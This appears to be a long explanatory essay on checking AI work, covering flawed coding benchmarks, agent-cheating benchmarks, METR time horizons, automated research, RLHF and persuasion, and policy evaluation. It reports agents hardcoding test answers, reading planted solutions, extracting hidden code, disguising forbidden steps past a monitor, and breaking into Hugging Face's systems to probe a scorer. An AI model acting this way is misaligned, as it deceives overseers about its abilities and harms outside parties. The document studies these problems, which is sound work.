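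The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, roughly one in six of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests would reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed change was good. A change can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. METR's sample was also small and did not concentrate on the problems that defeat strong models.

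A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer, so passing such a test is better evidence of memory than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` option that the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the problem, the model wrote that it recalled such an option from around that version of the software. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

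OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

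Leaving out broken tasks whose tests are too lenient, which would raise scores, about 23% of all tasks have faults that tend to make correct work fail, by the agents' lower count. If no model could pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have met some requirements that the descriptions left out, perhaps by guessing them from the surrounding code or remembering the original change.

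Lenient tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones for someone who relies on the code, and they are harder for audits to find. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are likely to turn up. In the second audit, the engineers named insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two groups.

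### How often models game the tests

The restaurant's first program was an honest mistake, but the program with three stored answers was reward hacking. The two can look the same from the score alone, so researchers have designed benchmarks that distinguish passing the tests from doing the job.

One approach is to hide some of the tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agents received a full description of each task and visible tests that each covered one feature. The hidden tests combined those features, as a user would, and required nothing beyond the description.

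The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It had a separate piece of code for each type of query, and the pieces failed when a query needed several of them at once. Another agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the processor. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the results of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

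The same search had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden tests, but dropped it because the table scored higher. AlphaEvolve's searches similarly favoured candidates that exploited a flawed scorer. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the difference came from programs like the database, where the agent built parts that worked separately but not together.

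The difference was larger for longer tasks. The largest difference was 21 points for tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The length of the reference solution explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the trend is awkward for oversight because people are less able to read the code when there is more of it.

Another approach is to set tasks that no honest program can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In the restaurant example, a test might require each of three people sharing a 900-cent bill to pay 301 cents. They told the models to follow the description and stop if they found a conflict, so a model could pass only by cheating.

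When the researchers changed one expected answer in each problem, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. In another version of the puzzles, with pairs of tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest prompt.

Neither method monitors the agent while it works. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the correct solution and the tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could find, and logged every attempt to open the files. They ran five models under instructions of varying strictness. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

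| Model | No instruction | Warned to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is the most realistic, because someone who sets a task can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list shortcuts nobody has noticed yet. All these rates are minimums, since the log doesn't record other ways of cheating.

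The cases in the first column may not all have been cheating. A note in the folder identified its contents as reference solutions and tests but did not forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the task without them. The log shows exactly which files an agent opened, but a person still has to decide whether opening them broke a rule.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two earlier benchmarks. The models cheated in 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, but in at most 2% on EvilGenie, which lets models tamper with the tests of ordinary programming problems. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the new benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore of little use without the conditions that produced it.

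### Three answers for one model

METR ran into the same problem in June 2026 when measuring AI progress. It estimates how long each task in its software suite takes a skilled person, then gives the tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

An invented example shows how cheating disturbs the calculation. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths:

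| Task length | Honest successes | Cheats | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

If cheats count as failures, the success rates are 90%, 50% and 10%, and the time horizon is 8 hours. If they count as successes, the model succeeds 80% of the time even on the longest tasks, so the horizon is beyond 32 hours and too long for the suite to measure. Leaving the cheats out gives 90%, 71% and 33%, which puts the horizon at about 17 hours. But the 33% is based on three attempts, and if the one honest success at 32 hours had been a failure, the estimate would be about 12 hours.

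For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR says none of the three figures is a robust measurement. It had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

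None of the three ways to score a cheat is obviously right. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as a success assumes it could have. Discarding cheats would be fair if they were equally common on easy and hard tasks. But Roth and colleagues found that agents tend to open the planted files more often on harder tasks, so discarding cheats probably removes more of the hard cases and makes the model look better than it is.

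All three estimates also depend on noticing the cheats. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, so finding it requires looking at how the model got its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Checking outcomes alone could not have produced even the lowest of the three estimates, and a cheat that nobody noticed counts as an honest success whichever method METR uses.

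METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because METR had used confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

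In November METR published an update whose title says that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range of the measurement, but they may also bring more of the problems described here, since agents gamed harder tasks more often and longer programs had larger hidden faults.

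### What the final state leaves out

A coding benchmark at least ends with code that somebody can examine. Companies also give agents open-ended jobs on live systems, where automatic checks usually test the state of the system after the agent has finished.

Suppose a company's monthly sales report fails because a shared disk is full, and a manager asks an agent to get it working. The checker confirms that the report exists and that its total matches the accounts. One agent deletes its own temporary files and runs the report. Another deletes a different team's backups. A third finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to run the report on a machine it has no permission to use. A fourth sends the customer list to an outside website that processes it for free. All four agents produce a correct report and pass the check.

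The manager could extend the check by comparing the disk before and after the task. This would reveal the missing backups, but someone would have to decide which changes are acceptable, because even the careful agent deleted files. Using the password may leave no trace on the disk, and reading a confidential document leaves none. The customers whose details went to the website are outside the company, so inspecting its machines would not show what happened to their data. Like the schedule for the town's power, the agent's work has effects that the check does not cover.

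Something similar happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

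A checker that looked only at the agents' submitted solutions could not have revealed an attack on a company outside the evaluation. This is worse than an ordinary gap in coverage because the agents' efforts to satisfy the checker seem to have caused the harm. A careless agent may damage something by accident, but an agent that tries to find out how it will be scored has a reason to search places unrelated to the task.

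### Better tests, hidden tests and proofs

Engineers have known for decades that tests are incomplete. They can write better tests, hide the tests from whoever writes the code, or replace them with a formal specification and a proof. There is evidence that each remedy helps with part of the problem.

Better tests sometimes help. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, and the gap between visible and hidden scores on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The extra tests helped when an agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback to do it properly. When the work was too difficult, the agent had more tests to pass but couldn't write a better program.

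Faults also remained in SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half, even though three experts had reviewed each problem before it was included. OpenAI notes, however, that AI models now make such faults easier to find, because they can examine the tests and attempted solutions in more detail than was practical before.

Adding random tests takes little effort, and they would be enough for the restaurant's function because most bills leave a remainder. But a hundred random tests will miss a fault that affects one input in 1,000 about 90% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. Random tests of ordinary programs also have no guarantee like that of Freivalds' test, and an agent that knows how the testers draw their inputs can write code that fails only on inputs they won't draw.

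Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating almost to zero in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems because they could no longer use the tests as feedback. Letting agents read the tests without changing them restored most of that performance but stopped only some kinds of cheating. Hidden tests can also cover too little. In both of METR's review studies, the agents never saw the tests, and reviewers rejected much of the code that passed them.

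Solutions and hidden tests are also hard to keep secret. In METR's first study, the agent found the original human solution online in several runs, which METR had to discard. GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests may not be the best way to detect cheating, either. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model asked to judge the code was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. However, the AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger projects.

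Removing the reason for cheating can be an easier fix. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help with a task that seemed impossible, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

A formal specification for the restaurant program could require that the shares add up to the bill and that no two shares differ by more than one cent. A proof that the program meets these conditions would cover every possible bill, not only the tested ones, so it would rule out both the missing cent and the table of stored answers. The specification would accept a correct program whoever paid the extra cent, even if the same regular customer always came first in the list and always paid it.

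There is less evidence for larger software. The Lean version of zlib shows that an AI system can prove an important property of a real program, but neither METR nor OpenAI tested formal specifications on the tasks in their studies. A proof would probably not have caught some of the problems METR's reviewers raised. It can establish that a function returns the right answer, but nobody has a formal definition of helpful documentation or of code that is easy to change.

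For agents, the closest thing to a proof is a limit that the computer enforces. An operating system can block a program from opening a folder without anyone having to judge the agent's motives. Such limits work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A written instruction is weaker still. Roth and colleagues told GLM-5.2 not to read the contents of a folder that held the solution and the tests. In one run, the model executed both, then noted in its reasoning that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

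## Research judgment and policy, where no quick check exists

The restaurant's owner knows what a correct bill looks like, even if the first three tests failed to capture it. Someone who gives an AI system an open research question often can't describe a correct answer in advance, and a government may wait decades to learn whether a reform worked, so adding more tests helps little in either case.

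### What a computer can check in research

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent whether a new training method helps. A computer can check that the agent's code runs, that the score on a chosen benchmark rises, and that the reported numbers match the experiments' output. It can't check whether the benchmark measures anything people care about, or whether the question was worth a month's work.

Deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion also takes judgment. Suppose a new method improves results by 1 point on average, and the improvement varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agent tries four datasets, its average result has a standard error, the typical distance from the true value, of 2/√4 = 1 point. By a common convention, researchers accept an effect when the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero, here 2 points. The agent's average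 will reach that only about 16% of the time, so the agent will usually drop a method that works, even though every number in its report is correct.

With sixteen datasets, the standard error falls to half a point, so the true effect of 1 point is two standard errors from zero. A checker could require sixteen datasets, but only after someone had decided that a 1-point effect was worth finding and that these datasets resembled the ones that matter.

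### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research avoid such judgments by giving the agent a score to improve. Others submit AI-written papers to blind peer review, where two committees can reach opposite verdicts on the same paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to review the agent's work. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

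One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tables a model works on no longer resemble the data it was prepared for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and close to their own first ideas.

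The agents went wrong in deciding what the results meant and what to do next. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six ways of reading a warning signal from inside the model, found that none worked well, and argued that no such signal could help. A reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents relied on small or artificial data, much like the agent with four datasets.

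The agents received plenty of criticism, but it didn't fix their papers. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little of interest remained. They also had access to outside reviewing tools, and when the most lenient of these gave an early draft a favorable review, both agents cited it in their final reports.

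Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI reviewers could act as the missing checker, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had nearly the same record. The AI reviewer would have to be tested on good papers to find out whether it recognises them.

Two papers are also a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had no option to report failure, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar faults. The team plans to test newer models, which may well do better.

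### Research with a score to raise

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did far better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had them try to reduce ten known failings of smaller language models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure or obeying disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Five agents worked on each failing in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes of processor time on it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

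The score for each failing combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies these shares together before taking the root, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on just one test. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%.

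They also never saw the test questions, and one entire benchmark per failing stayed hidden from them. The top method for each of the ten failings beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failings that the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had one attempt and no score to learn from, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. (The hidden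 benchmark guards against this, because luck on one test doesn't carry over to another.)

In another experiment, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. When a score is good and quick, an agent can try a poor direction, see the result and try another, so choosing well at the start matters less. The agents that wrote the rejected papers had no comparable score to help them decide when to give up. The studies also differ in that publishing at a leading conference is harder than beating an untrained model, and the alignment agents worked in teams.

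People had already supplied much of the judgment by choosing the ten failings and validating the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in these targets. A new or rare failing has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Some failings may appear only when a system works for days, and testing for them would take too long to repeat hundreds of times. The checks for side effects covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method could damage some other ability unnoticed. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

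These gaps matter more as the models become more powerful. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and in about 60 hours brought that version's score on a simulated audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The audit covers the same ten failings, so it doesn't measure how close the two versions are in other respects.

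Some agents cheated even when the target was clear. A monitor read the agents' records and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery". In others it had imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt, but they caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

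### Ten reassuring papers

Somebody still has to decide what such results imply about the system a company wants to release. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats this as the hardest step, because each piece of evidence can be sound and the overall conclusion still wrong. In the paper's hypothetical example, ten studies each suggest that a new AI system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), but all ten share a hidden assumption.

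Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a company starts with a 50% estimate that the system is scheming. Each study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the system is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every study gives a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. The same ten results then leave a 19% chance of scheming.

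More studies of the same kind barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the theory. The 10% is somebody's judgment about an untested idea, so no computer can look it up. An AI system that wrote all ten studies is also likely to bring the same blind spots to each. Splitting the judgment into smaller ones might help, though *Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, an untested proposal for doing this in science, notes that existing methods suit verifiable tasks rather than open-ended claims.

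### Approval as a checker

When no score captures the aim, developers can ask people whether the work looks good. They do this on a large scale in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict the ratings, because asking a person every time would cost too much. Approval is only a partial check, and training favors answers that win it whether or not they are good.

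Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and another to write short programs. They paid people to judge the output, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The judges approved the models' output more often after the training than before it, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, although its accuracy hardly ever improved. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

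The models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests a hurried judge would try. Many researchers read this as a warning about ordinary RLHF, because Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and doubted that. The program had cut the stories off after a few hundred words, so for about 87% of the questions the model never saw enough to work out the answer. The reward model saw none of the story. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

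Chandna and colleagues then reran only one of the three set-ups, without the human judging, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy even when they cut the stories short again, so it isn't clear how much each fault had contributed. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

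The corrected result is reassuring for tasks where the judge can see the evidence that settles the question, because telling the truth is then the easiest way to please the judge. Wen and colleagues replied that the experiment's limits were realistic, because people who check AI work rarely have time to read everything. That is a weak defence of an experiment they described as standard, but the limits are realistic for a reviewer of a safety assessment based on thousands of AI-written experiments.

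Evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed experiment points the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplace products, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements in the model's answers.

The ratings may not reflect settled opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people asked about values often make up an opinion from cues in the wording. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from two collections of ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. So the verdict a model learns can depend on which raters are kept.

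### Persuasion without accuracy

A reviewer who talks to the system may be easier to mislead than one who only reads its work. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested how persuasive current models are in conversation (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again.

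AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did. Random members of the public shifted them by about 5 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI raised their figure to about 10, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 7 pence, and an AI model increased it by 21 pence.

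The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It made about 37 factual claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that the other side had lied (0.05).

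In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that where special training or prompting made models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate. A developer who judged success by whether reviewers were persuaded would therefore risk selecting for errors.

These participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with strangers, and an expert with time and access to the data should be harder to sway. The effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. That suggests easy precautions for human reviewers, such as limiting the length of the AI's case and waiting before they decide, though neither would make an unsupported claim easier to check.

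### No immediate and no ultimate test

Policy solutions were hard to check long before AI existed. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, described the difficulty in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing crime or deciding where to build a road. A chess player knows when the puzzle is solved, but they argued that wicked problems have no immediate or ultimate test of a solution. A policy keeps having consequences, and later ones may outweigh all its earlier benefits, so its evaluation is never complete.

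Even the part of a policy that officials can measure takes a long time to show. Suppose unemployment in a country would average 7% without a new training programme, and everyone knows this. Each year's rate differs from the average by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The programme lowers the average by 1 point. After n years the standard error of the measured average is 2/√n, and the effect reaches two standard errors when

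1 = 2 × 2/√n,

which gives √n = 4 and n = 16.

The numbers are the same as for the agent and its datasets. A researcher can run sixteen datasets in an afternoon, but the country needs sixteen years, spanning several governments, to collect as much evidence.

Sixteen years is also optimistic. After that long, the expected result is exactly on the threshold, so the country has only an even chance of passing it. For an 80% chance, it needs about 32 years. Real booms and slumps also last longer than a year, and if half of each year's departure from the average carries over into the next, the sixteen years increase to about 47.

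The effect is even harder to detect if officials don't know the 7% baseline and have to estimate it from the sixteen years before the programme. The average for those years has a standard error of half a point. The later years add their own uncertainty, so the standard error of the difference stays above half a point however long officials wait, and the effect never quite reaches two standard errors.

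The baseline is a guess at what would have happened in the same country over the same years without the programme, which nobody can observe. Economists call this the *counterfactual*. If unemployment falls after the programme starts, its supporters can credit the programme and its opponents the world economy, because the figures alone fit both explanations.

Sometimes a government can create a comparison, for example by choosing 32 of 64 similar districts by lottery and running the programme only there. If yearly swings in the districts are independent and have the same standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two groups after one year has a standard error of 2 × √(1/32 + 1/32), or half a point. One year then gives the precision that would otherwise take sixteen, and shocks that hit all the districts equally cancel out. Where such trials are possible, they are probably the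 best way to check a policy.

Many decisions can't be checked with a trial first. A country can't try out a currency union in half its districts. Rittel and Webber gave the example of a motorway, which a city can't build as an experiment and then easily correct if it works badly. By then, the homes in its path are gone and people have arranged their lives around it. The circumstances of such a decision also won't recur.

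People may also disagree about what the policy is for. Suppose the programme puts 100,000 more people in work and, by increasing competition for jobs, lowers the wages of the other 9 million workers by 1%. Two voters can accept every figure and still disagree about whether the programme succeeded, and more data won't settle this. An AI adviser can recommend the programme or oppose it without making any mistake that a checker could find. Someone has to decide how much a job counts against a wage cut before the advice can be scored.

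### Forecasts as a slow check

Forecasting can make part of a policy argument exactly checkable. "The programme will help" is too vague to check, but "unemployment will be below 6% in December 2030" will turn out true or false when the statistics office publishes the figure, and nobody needs to understand how the forecaster reached it. This is a kind of outcome verification, but faster computers cannot shorten the wait for the result.

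Scoring can also encourage honesty in a way that approval doesn't, because a persuasive explanation has no effect on the score. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90% to sound more impressive raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

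In the study of the two rejected papers, Kirgis and colleagues ran a small exercise of this kind, asking twelve collaborators to predict the results before the runs. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts, and the agents did. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents got past almost every error. The runs soon settled both questions, and the collaborators learned that they had underrated the engineering. Their median estimate of the chance that reviewers would accept a paper was 30%. That estimate is harder to assess, because a rejection is compatible with a chance of 10%, 30% or 60%.

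Judging a forecaster takes many questions. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets half of them right on average, with a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 questions. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 100 independent questions to score two standard errors above chance. If the questions concern reforms that take ten years to show results, policymakers will have to decide before any forecaster has a useful record.

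Choosing between policies creates a further problem, because only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked. An AI adviser might forecast 6% unemployment if the government adopts a programme and 8% if it doesn't. The case for the programme rests on the difference between these forecasts, but if the government adopts it, the 8% forecast can never be checked. An adviser that favoured the programme could have forecast 12% instead, and no scoring rule would penalise it.

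The forecast that can be checked against an outcome can mislead too. Governments may be more likely to start training programmes when the economy is already recovering, so an adviser can correctly predict low unemployment after adoption even if the programme does nothing. Making some of the decisions by lottery would fix both problems, because either forecast might then be checked and the choice would no longer depend on the state of the economy. This is practical for choosing districts or awarding grants, but hardly for deciding whether to sign a treaty.

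### The case for slow feedback

People have still made progress with slow and noisy checks. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* uses this history to grant that repeated testing corrects bad judgment over time, at least in fields such as physics where hypotheses are easy to test. It describes psychology as less successful.

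A government also needs less certainty than a scientist, because it has to do something in the meantime. Suppose a reform either lowers unemployment by 1 point or raises it by 1 point, with the same known baseline and yearly noise as before. Officials keep the reform if average unemployment since it began is better than the baseline, and drop it otherwise. They make the right choice 69% of the time after one year and 84% after four. Waiting sixteen years would raise this to about 98%, but a bad reform would stay in place four times as long. For a decision that can easily be reversed, four years of noisy data may be enough.

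AI advisers could build track records faster than human ones. A system can answer thousands of questions about next month's figures. Researchers can also test it on projects finished after its training data ended, whose results it hasn't seen. This gives them years of feedback at once. If an adviser did well on many kinds of question, it would be reasonable to give its view on a pension reform some weight, as voters do with experienced officials whose reasoning they can't follow.

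The argument for trusting an adviser based on its record is strongest when decisions are frequent and their effects are reversible. It is weaker when the record comes from short-term questions and the decision concerns the next thirty years, since the adviser may be good at short-term questions and poor at long-term ones. It fails when the first serious mistake can't be undone.

Widespread use of one AI system would also remove some of the feedback on policy. When cities take advice from different advisers, some will do badly, and the rest can see it and change course. Cities that all follow the same model may adopt the same flawed policy at the same time, leaving no city with a different policy to compare against. Governments could avoid this by having a few cities decide without the model, if those cities accepted that they might miss out on good advice.

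## Ways to supply a missing checker

Researchers have proposed several ways to build a checker where none exists. Some have one AI system argue against another, so a person only has to settle the points where they disagree. Others try to describe more of the world precisely enough for a computer to check.

### Questioning a stronger party

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may be lying. For example, suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the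 friend can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

As in Freivalds' test, the guarantee comes from random choices that the other side can't predict. Questions can also work where no short certificate is known. For example, nobody knows a short certificate that works for every crowd that can't be split into three teams, but a powerful enough prover can convince a verifier that the split is impossible by answering a series of random questions. Computer scientists proved around 1990 that this works for every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

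The method only works on precise claims, so it can't settle whether a pension reform is wise. The prover may also need an enormous amount of computation. Verification is easier with two or more provers if at least one is honest. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover.

### Ten halvings

Suppose two bookkeepers add up the same 1,024 payments and get different totals. A judge who has no time to add up the list asks each of them for the running total after 512 payments. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this nine more times narrows the dispute to one payment. Both bookkeepers say the total before that payment was 40,112, and the payment was 37. One says the next total was 40,149 and the other says 40,159. The judge does one addition and rejects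 the second bookkeeper.

A dishonest bookkeeper can influence which addition the dispute ends on but can't keep it from ending on a wrong one, because correct additions from the right starting point never produce a wrong total. The judge's work barely grows with the length of the list. A million payments take 20 halvings and a billion take 30.

Some blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, use this method for computations that are too large to repeat on every machine. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how each party summarises the entire contents of its machine after a given step as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly forge. A binary search finds the step where the fingerprints diverge, and the blockchain simulates that one instruction. An attacker could still exhaust an honest party's time and resources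 by inventing thousands of rivals, so Nehab and Teixeira arrange the disputes as a tournament, in which the honest party needs about ten rounds to defeat a thousand rivals.

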